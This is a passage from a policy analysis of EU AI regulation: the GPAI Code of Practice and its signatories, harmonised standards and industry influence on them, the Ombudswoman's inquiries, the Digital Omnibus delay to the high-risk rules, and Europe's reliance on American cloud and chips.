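If attackers use the model to shut down a regional power grid two months after release, the company has two days to report this after learning that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company has to update the authorities at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It investigates its own model, but it also has to help users and other businesses report incidents to it or to the authorities.

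| Step | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who sees the result | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | The Code for four risks, the company for others | The company | The AI Office | The Commission |
| Acceptance criteria | The company | The company | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The Commission |
| Evaluation | The company, within the Code's quality rules | The company's testers | The AI Office | The Commission, which can demand access to the model |
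| Mitigation | The company | The company | The AI Office | The Commission, which can have the model recalled |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluator, under the same quality rules | An evaluator whom the company appoints | The company, the AI Office and readers of anything the evaluator publishes | The company can release the model anyway; the Commission can intervene |
| Model Report | The Code, which lists the contents | The company | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The Commission |
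| Incident reporting | The Code, which sets the deadlines | The company | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The Commission |

The Commission's powers in the last column come from the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models only since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. It can request information, demand access to models and have them recalled. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

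### Whether this makes companies co-stewards

Oleart and Flores Moleón are right that signatories do much of the regulatory work. Under the same system, each restaurant in the earlier example would choose its own refrigerator temperature, explain why food keeps at that temperature and send its logs to the inspector. The inspector could close the kitchen, but perhaps only after it had served its first guests.

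The approach was also familiar to the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) shows that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had their own safety frameworks by November 2025. OpenAI's dated from April and Anthropic's from May, before the final Code appeared. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing voluntarily, and collects passages from company documents relevant to the draft's individual safety measures.

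Such overlap fits the claim that companies turn their own methods into official best practice. The Code's glossary is more direct evidence, because it defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best at a given time. That comes close to letting the industry set its own standard. But the Code requires tests of dangerous capabilities to be "state of the art", a higher standard that the glossary places at the forefront of research, governance and technology. A university laboratory that invents a better test could raise that standard for every signatory.

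Signatories also face public oversight when they change their frameworks, whereas a company that weakened a purely voluntary framework had to answer mainly to its critics. A signatory must send the AI Office the new version and explain what it changed and why. The Commission can then ask whether the change is compatible with the Act and whether the company followed the old version while that version was in force.

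AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary published two days after the Code, predicted that the Code would probably make leading companies' practices safer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Neither assessment contradicts the description of companies as co-stewards, because a company can help govern itself and still behave more safely than it would with no rules.

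The objection that companies have too much discretion is strongest for the acceptance criteria. A company can test its model thoroughly, report the results honestly and still accept a risk that most people would reject. The Code does not require companies to let the people exposed to a risk help decide how much of it is acceptable. It only recognises, in an introductory passage, the value of involving experts or lay representatives of civil society in understanding a model's effects, and mentions community consultations as one possible way to gather information.

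Common thresholds would take that decision away from the companies, but the drafters would have needed enough evidence to set them. Setting them too low would block useful models, and setting them too high would give official approval to dangerous releases. The present arrangement postpones that choice. Once the AI Office has several Model Reports, it will be able to compare how different companies justify their tiers for the same risk. It is free to challenge the most permissive tiers, but it has to be willing and able to do so.

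### Who answers for risk inside the company

The Code is more specific about how a company should organise itself. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A board committee could oversee the whole process, while the heads of research or product manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them but can't also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the system works and tells the board.

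The purpose is to separate the people who benefit from an early release from those who judge whether it is safe. A company that sets itself up this way can presume that it has met the measure on responsibilities, provided the arrangement suits the risks of its models. But all four parts can belong to one company and face the same commercial pressure, and the Code calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate".

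On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, which the Commission found most in need of clarification. The interpretation draws on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules. It also applies two general principles of EU law, that a burden should be proportionate to its aim and that a rule should have practical effect. The report uses the results to set out priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

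The report also compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries. This gives officials a standard that AI companies did not create, which is some evidence against the idea that public authorities simply adopt the companies' methods. The checklist should make it harder for a provider to appoint a risk officer in name only.

The report's legal weight is less clear. Signatories accept that they should interpret the safety chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office. But the report is written as an answer to a research question, with recommendations, so a company could argue that it isn't official guidance. It also appeared more than 15 months after the Code, by which time signatories had already had to decide who was responsible for what.

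### What a company gains by signing

Signing the Code mainly changes how the Commission supervises a company. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), the Office promised signatories "streamlined compliance" and less administrative work, and said it would focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. Signatories can therefore prepare for known questions instead of guessing how officials will interpret a few general sentences in the Act.

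The Office also said it would not necessarily treat signatories as breaking their promises if they didn't carry out every measure immediately after signing. It would assume good faith and help them adhere to the Code. Some patience was reasonable, because the Code appeared only three weeks before the duties began and some of its cybersecurity measures take time to install.

A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, according to a European Commission Q&A. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", in which the company compares its measures with the Code's. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about what the companies are doing.

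The Code also affects companies that reject it. A company can in theory design a completely different safety system, but it may have to explain every difference between that system and the Code. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the Code the "default" way to demonstrate compliance. Companies' influence on the drafting therefore matters more, because their requests may have shaped the standard that everyone else is compared with.

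Signing the Code doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and Samwald and colleagues say in the chapter's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. There is good reason for this, because the Code leaves so much open. A signatory could follow every step but set its tier for cyber attacks so high that no model will ever reach it. The Commission can accept that this company followed the procedure and still find that it failed to reduce the risk, without first having to overcome a presumption that it complied.

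On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began, the Commission and the board of member state representatives declared the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission therefore did not need its fallback power to replace an inadequate code with common rules of its own. So far, that power has served mainly as a background threat. It could have strengthened the drafters' position against companies that refused to cooperate, but using it in August 2025 would have meant admitting that a nearly year-long process had failed.

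The AI Office says it will review the Code at least every two years, as the drafters had recommended. It would then invite signatories to sign the new version, though they can withdraw at any time. Companies could respond to a stricter version by refusing to sign it, much as Google withdrew from the fact-checking commitments of the disinformation code. They would lose the easier supervision that signatories get, and how much that worries them will depend on how demanding the Office is with companies that don't sign.

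### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Mistral AI and Pleias. The list did not include Meta, Apple, Nvidia or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Companies missing from the list have not necessarily refused to sign, since they may not think the duties apply to them.

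xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's response was that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties through "alternative adequate means". The choice is interesting because xAI accepted by far the longest chapter and left out the two short ones. For this company at least, detailed safety procedures were apparently not the main obstacle.

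Google signed the whole Code, but with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google expressed concern about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow down approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. It also wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began", and thanked the organisers for the chance to comment. This is useful evidence about influence because one of the most active companies in the drafting thought the text had moved in a direction it liked, though it doesn't show that Google's comments caused the change.

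Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, after OpenAI had hinted that it would, according to the lawyer Corinne Khayat. Meta's complaint that the Code went too far is evidence against the view that large technology companies, as a group, got the Code they wanted. Meta had access to the drafters and plenty of money for compliance, so it would have had little reason to refuse if the Code simply served the interests of such companies.

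A more modest version of the claim still holds. The large companies compete with each other and have different businesses, so the same rule can suit one and hurt another. A company can maintain the chapter's safeguards more easily if it keeps its model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and block users. Meta had released many of its models for anyone to download, and a company has much less control over a copy on someone else's computer. Meta had also trained on pirated books, which made promises about copyright riskier. Either fact might help explain Meta's refusal, but neither proves its motive.

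Refusing is also easier for a company of Meta's size, which can hire lawyers to write a gap analysis and engineers to answer the AI Office's extra requests. The Code is legally voluntary for everyone, but a start-up with 30 employees may find that signing is the only option it can afford, even if it dislikes some of the commitments.

Signatures aren't proof that the Code serves a company either. Google might have signed because it liked the text, or because it expected refusing to be more expensive. It would be more informative to know what signatories have done only because of the Code, such as delaying a release or hiring an evaluator. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). An account like that can show that a company's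 practices match the Code, but not that the company adopted them because of it.

### The missing energy figures

One dispute is over whether the Code requires less than the law when a provider doesn't know how much energy its model consumed. Under the Act, the provider can meet its documentation duty by basing the figure on the computing resources it used, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. The Code's documentation form also asks for energy use, but it excuses providers that lack "critical information" from the company supplying their computing power or hardware, according to the Green Software Foundation, which promotes software with lower carbon emissions.

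Sergey Lagodinsky, an MEP who followed the Act through the legislative process, called this a loophole that violates the Act. In July 2025 he urged the Commission to fix it when assessing the Code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission declared the Code adequate three days after Bertuzzi's report. By the end of October, Lagodinsky had complained to the European Ombudswoman, arguing that the exemption made the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

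His legal argument looks strong, because the Act allows estimates. Suppose a developer knows only that training took 10²⁵ operations and that chips like those it rented perform about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule of electricity, including cooling. Dividing the two gives 2.5 × 10¹³ joules, or about seven gigawatt-hours. The true figure might be half or twice as much, but an official would still know roughly how much electricity the training used. A developer that knows too little about its hardware to make even this estimate could reasonably claim an exemption, but such cases should be rare.

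In November 2024 Irina Orssich, who headed the Commission's work on AI policy, said that energy use had been "hardly possible to measure" during the negotiations on the Act and that officials were looking for benchmarks (Euronews, 2024). A study for the Commission has since been developing a way to measure energy use during training and everyday operation, and a possible energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Better methods would help, but the Act's documentation duty doesn't depend on them.

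The Ombudswoman opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy, explain why it believed it could not assess individual parts of the Code, and say how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act. This binding decision would have given the Code "general validity" across the EU, and Lagodinsky had suggested it so that the Code would apply uniformly. She requested a first meeting with the Commission by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

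The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data. This does not oblige the Commission to change anything. But even if the Commission cannot rewrite the experts' text, its AI Office says it can issue guidance on concepts in the Code and propose updates to it. The Office could, for example, say that a provider that lacks information from a supplier may omit an exact figure but must still make an estimate.

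The exemption cannot cancel the legal duty, so a signatory that leaves the energy field empty may still be breaking the Act. But the AI Office has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and a company that uses the exemption is following it. Large cloud companies often hold the missing information, since many AI developers rent computing power from them. The exemption spares the developer from estimating it and puts no pressure on the cloud company to provide it. The exemption therefore leaves public authorities more reliant on what large infrastructure companies choose to disclose than the Act alone would.

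## Technical standards and the Digital Omnibus, 2023 to July 2026

The Code applies only to general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. Private standards bodies write them, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply, a benefit the Code does not give. The standards for AI are late, and the delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in 2026.

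### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act requires the provider of a hiring tool to manage the tool's risks and use suitable data. But it doesn't specify how large a gap between the tool's error rates for men and women is acceptable, or which test the provider should use to measure it. Harmonised standards should provide at least some of these details.

The process began in May 2023, when the Commission formally asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, the Commission reportedly left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained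 the upper hand there.

CEN and CENELEC do the work in a joint committee, JTC 21. Experts write the drafts in its five working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach consensus. National delegations vote and make the strategic decisions. Each national body first agrees on a position in a "mirror committee" of its members, and its delegation must then present that position at the European level.

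Once a draft is ready, the national bodies invite comments from anyone interested, and the members of CEN and CENELEC vote formally on it. The European Commission assesses the approved standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where EU laws appear. The presumption of compliance begins only with that publication. The Parliament or a member state can still object, in which case the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

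The EU has used this approach since 1985, mainly for product safety. A laboratory can measure how quickly a toy burns, and people rarely disagree that a toy that burns quickly is unsafe. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, which people disagree about much more. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in this work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step for detecting bias and still sell a system that discriminates. Since the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, people outside the company might not notice until the system was in use.

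### The count of committee members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles or whom others described as members, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. By January 2025 it had found 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
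| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory combined the first two groups to conclude that corporate interests held 55% of the seats. It had some reason to, because consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, and its sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where the companies have no office. But a consultant might also work for a small manufacturer, and without consultants the corporate share falls to 38%.

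The count is weaker evidence about Big Tech than about industry as a whole. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, including Philips. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American companies, as many as represented civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. The Chinese technology company Huawei also had four.

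The method also missed many people. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged the gap but saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention their membership. This seems optimistic, because consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants have no such incentive.

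The committee's secretariat did not answer the request for a list of members. CEN and CENELEC later wrote, in an annex to the Commission's correspondence with the European Ombudswoman, that under their rules working documents should stay within the participating organisations and the public can comment once a draft is ready. They said that a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers went beyond what is customary for standards. They gave no membership figures. ETUC, the trade union confederation that produces the newsletter, must follow the same restrictions. Its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers to their national standards body for details because all ongoing projects are confidential.

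The European Commission's description of the membership changed. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire among the experts, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

These figures may be compatible. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, then 89 of the 143 members (62%) in Corporate Europe Observatory's data would also fall outside industry. This is hard to check because the results are on an online platform that only participants can use. The Commission also wrote that the platform's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. It therefore has no official figures to check the balance it wants.

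### Votes, meetings and the international shortcut

National delegations vote, so the number of people in the working groups matters less than it seems. A company with branches in several countries can join several national bodies and put its employees on each body's mirror committee. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager.

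Civil society has even fewer seats on the national committees that publish their membership. Industry made up more than half of the French committee, while civil society had 4%. On the British committee, which takes part despite Brexit, only two of 89 members came from civil society. Industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including the Irish one. They have to present the position their national committee agreed on, so they can't simply vote in Microsoft's interest. But the head of a delegation chooses how strongly to defend that position and when to ask an awkward question. In February 2024 the Irish body and Microsoft hosted a full meeting of JTC 21 in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. The Commission saw no problem with the Dublin meeting and pointed out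 that a university had hosted the next one.

The EU tries to strengthen the other side by paying four organisations to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standard-setting. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for their work on all subjects, including AI. They have no vote, but some have gained influential positions. The small business organisation leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and ETUC, which represents workers, leads a group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation seems to follow the AI work without actively participating.

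ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, had already published a standard on AI management, called 42001. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees said that large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it, which would have suited companies that already followed it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the editor responsible for the subject in JTC 21, the European committee.

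The attempt failed, at least in its original form. The international standard describes how an organisation should manage itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The standard also treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, so a provider could follow it by protecting its own reputation and profits, while the Act requires the provider to protect people who use its product or are affected by it. The Commission ruled that the standard did not meet the Act's requirements for quality management, and the committee went through the text line by line to see what it could keep.

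Companies may have been more successful through international standards. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 had a high or very high similarity to international ones, and corporate employees had edited six of the seven international standards with a listed editor. This gave companies an early say in the wording, but similar wording isn't necessarily bad for the public, and European experts had also worked on some of the international texts.

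### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies secretly write rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September.

The legal dispute was mostly about when a standard becomes part of EU law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public has an overriding interest in free access to harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, and that the ruling therefore did not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

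The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under those rules, companies that sell AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but a much weaker one to requiring their disclosure, because a company's engineer could still explain how a test works if everyone knew who employed the engineer.

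The Ombudswoman was not fully satisfied. In a letter published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

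The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. For example, seven officials had registered to follow the committee's work. But she also encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions, which she announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

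The decision weakens the claim that the Commission has handed control of the standards to industry. It does less to settle whether a few companies have too much influence over the drafts, because the Ombudswoman investigates the administration, not companies. Legislators may be able to settle the question of openness themselves. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. The Parliament and the Council could add a duty to publish members' affiliations.

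### How late standards became a reason for delay

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, leaving companies some time to use them before most of the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August 2026. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. A year later it told the Ombudswoman that it was "concerned by the delay" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. By then the Official Journal had not published a reference to any harmonised standard for the AI Act.

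The standards were apparently still unfinished in November 2026, when the Ombudswoman suggested how the standards bodies should develop them, so companies can't yet rely on a complete set of harmonised standards for high-risk AI.

Without standards, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications has to interpret the Act itself. It might spend a year building a testing system and then discover that the standard requires a different one. This is a good argument for postponement, and it applies especially to small companies, which can't pay several consultants for competing interpretations.

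The Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission wrote that it was not planning to do this, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. By July it had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Such guidelines help companies work out whether they have to comply, but they don't replace a technical standard for how to do so.

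Industry was responsible for part of the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute over the international standard held up the work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the people it interviewed suspected that large companies wanted such delays to keep the work at the international level. If this is true, companies helped cause the delay that later became a reason to postpone their own duties. But the suspicion comes partly from anonymous sources, and the dispute concerned only one of the ten subjects.

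Some of the delay had causes other than lobbying. The Commission first requested the standards in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and its 2025 request had to adapt the work to the final law. The committee also had to write a kind of standard that nobody had written before. Turning a right to equal treatment into a test that every company can repeat would probably have taken longer than expected even without lobbying.

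### What the AI part of the Omnibus changed

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus package on 19 November 2025, with one proposal to amend the AI Act and another to amend data protection law and other digital rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval of the AI part on 29 June 2026, after the Parliament had adopted it earlier that month. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply.

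| Subject | Proposal of November 2025 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | Start after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are available, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery | The same condition, with 2 August 2028 as the latest date | Start on 2 August 2028 |
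| Banned practices | No new bans | Two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office | A larger role in enforcement | A larger role in enforcement |

The rules had been due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, so the delays are 16 months and a year. The main change from the proposal to the final law is that the start no longer depends on the standards. The legal scholars Felix Bieker and Katherine Nolan had criticised the proposal in Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) for making the rules wait for a Commission decision. The adopted regulation sets fixed dates instead, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* notes.

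Fixed dates give companies more certainty and change the incentives in JTC 21. Under the proposal, slow progress on the standards could have delayed the rules until the latest permitted date. Now the rules start even if the standards are missing, so a company that slows down the committee also makes its own preparations harder. This discourages delay only if companies believe that legislators will not move the dates again, which is harder to believe now that they have done so once.

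Bieker and Nolan also objected that the proposal would largely exempt high-risk systems already on the market. The original Act contained a similar exemption, which ends if the provider significantly changes the system's design. But a later start date gives companies more time to release systems that qualify for the exemption. For example, a provider could sell a hiring tool in 2027 without the testing and documentation that the original timetable would have required.

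Legislators made the final text stricter than the proposal in one respect by adding two bans, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. Other changes make compliance easier for some kinds of businesses, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

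### The separate data-protection proposals

The proposed changes to data protection could matter more to AI developers than the delay does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts what companies can do with information about identifiable people. Bieker and Nolan describe four changes that would loosen these restrictions:

- Data with names removed would count as personal only for those who can identify the people behind it.
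- "Scientific research", which enjoys some exceptions, would include research for commercial purposes.
- Companies could rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for using personal data to train AI.
- Developers could in some cases collect sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, for training.

A company that trains a model on billions of web pages inevitably collects personal information and can't ask everyone for permission, so clearer rules would considerably reduce its legal risk. European developers would benefit too, but most of the companies that train the largest models on the most data are American. The European commissioner Michael McGrath called the GDPR changes minimal. Bieker and Nolan disagree, because a narrower definition of personal data would affect every other rule in the GDPR.

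As of early December 2026, these proposals appear not to have become law. The AI regulation makes only a limited change in this area, extending the legal basis for using certain personal data to detect bias. For example, the provider of a hiring tool may need to know applicants' ethnic origin to check whether the tool disadvantages some of them. In news reports, "the Omnibus" can therefore mean either a law already in force or proposals that may still change.

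### Who gained from the delay

The postponement mainly benefits companies that sell or use high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, the rules that now start in December 2027 cover AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Large American companies sell software for several of these purposes, so they also gained time. The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

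European companies had some of the most obvious reasons to want the delay. Manufacturers of medical devices and machinery already have to comply with product safety law and now have until August 2028 to add the AI requirements. Banks also welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), although from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. In July 2025, the heads of large European companies had asked for a two-year delay, and they got part of what they wanted.

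Political support also came from within Europe. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had written an influential report on European competitiveness for the Commission. In September 2025 he called for a pause in applying the AI Act until the EU better understood its drawbacks, and for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR. The Commission would have heard these arguments even without American companies, which may have wanted the same things.

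In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated from the EU's lobby register that digital companies and their associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared the most, at €10 million.

These figures come from the companies' own declarations and cover all digital policy, from online advertising to copyright. They don't show how much anyone spent on the Omnibus or what effect the spending had. Spending rose by about a third in two years, which suggests that companies considered lobbying worthwhile. Meta is unlikely to have spent most of its budget on postponing rules for medical devices, and the proposed GDPR changes are probably more valuable than that delay to a company that trains large models.

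Small firms gained time and some easier requirements. They had also suffered most from the missing standards, because large companies can afford to prepare for several possible versions of a rule. But a small firm that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent money that a competitor saved by waiting. A start-up that sells compliance tests for high-risk systems would have had to wait another 16 months for some of its expected customers.

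More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had urged the Commission in November 2025 to abandon the package. The delay mostly harms people who have no say in it, such as a job applicant rejected by an unreliable system in early 2027. That person can still use existing laws against discrimination, but the Act's duties to test the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight will not yet be in force to help show what went wrong.

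Large companies therefore benefited from the delay, but the delay is weak evidence that American technology companies in particular shaped the result. European manufacturers and banks also wanted it, the Commission could reasonably justify it because the standards were late, and the final law added bans and enforcement powers. The case for American companies' influence would be stronger if the GDPR changes passed in a form that the largest model developers had requested.

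### A break with earlier policy or more of the same

In their August study, Oleart and Flores Moleón present the Omnibus as an acceleration of what the EU was already doing. In the abstract of their conference paper about the Omnibus, they place more emphasis on change, calling the proposal a "turning point" towards treating deregulation as necessary for innovation. They argue that it normalised the idea that the EU can join the "AI race" only if it lowers its standards for democracy and fundamental rights.

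Both descriptions could be correct if the EU's goals stayed the same and its methods changed. The AI Act already aimed to encourage the use of AI as well as protect people from it. In 2024 legislators treated these aims as compatible, on the grounds that people would trust AI more if the law made it safer. In 2025 the Commission began to describe some of the Act's safeguards as a burden on growth.

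Bieker and Nolan likewise see an "extraordinary shift" in the Commission's approach and point to its withdrawal of a proposed AI liability law. They attribute the shift partly to a fear of missing out on AI. But they also trace the conflict between the market and fundamental rights to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which tried to serve both. On this view, the compromise was always uneasy, and the Commission has now moved further towards one side of it.

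The adopted text looks less like a break than the proposal did. It keeps the Act's risk categories and its main duties for high-risk systems, and sets a definite start date for those duties. The complaint in Verfassungsblog that the Omnibus changed little apart from the timetable therefore describes the final law better than the fear of deregulation does. The companion paper's abstract is about the proposal, so its claim about lower safeguards doesn't necessarily apply to the version that passed.

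The change was unusually fast. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, before most of the high-risk rules had applied. Legislators therefore had no experience of how these rules worked in practice, and were responding to missing standards and predictions about costs.

Casey and Colonna (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus on AI, Legislative Legitimacy*, ask why such a new law needed changing so urgently. They argue that three "races" had created a dilemma for the EU, which wanted to regulate AI early, wanted European companies to compete for dominance in AI, and had to keep its rules current as the technology changed. Regulating early made the other two harder. An early law can set an example for the rest of the world, but legislators have to write it before the standards exist and before they know what the technology will look like.

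In their view, the Omnibus responds to this dilemma by putting political and operational considerations (roughly, whether the Act is acceptable and workable) ahead of legal and cultural ones (legal stability and the values the Act expresses). The fixed dates restore some stability. But for companies that followed the original timetable, waiting would have cost less, so they may delay preparing for the new deadlines.

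According to The Brussels Times, the Ombudswoman found that the Commission had not sufficiently justified the urgency of some other proposals from 2025 or properly documented why it skipped steps such as public consultations and impact assessments. The Commission agreed to record and explain such decisions in future. When it skips these steps, smaller organisations lose an official opportunity to comment, while a company with a permanent office in Brussels can still ask for a meeting.

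## Dependence on American cloud, chips and models

Most of the chips, data centres and models that companies in Europe use come from American companies. The Omnibus gave companies more time to comply with the AI Act but did not change this. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that the Code entrenches the dependence. Market figures can show how dependent Europe is, but the effect of the rules is harder to establish because Europe already depended on American suppliers before the Act.

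### Chips, data centres, cloud and models

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. The main alternatives, such as Google's own AI chips, are also American designs. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the EU had 9.8% of the global chip value chain in 2022, and that the Commission expected this to reach 11.7% by 2030, against a target of 20%. The dependence is partly mutual, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the EU some bargaining power, but it doesn't help European developers who need large numbers of chips now.

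The EU had 20% of the world's data centre capacity in 2025 and the United States 42%, although their economies are of similar size. These figures appear in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied a proposed law on cloud computing and AI. The report put the EU's capacity at 12.4 gigawatts, almost 3 gigawatts below demand. The capacity estimate comes from a study by several consultancies, including Wavestone, whose business with Microsoft was part of the complaint about the drafting of the Code.

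Many data centres in Europe belong to American companies or rent space to them. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of demand for European data centres by 2028. Building more data centres in Europe would therefore not necessarily reduce its dependence on these companies.

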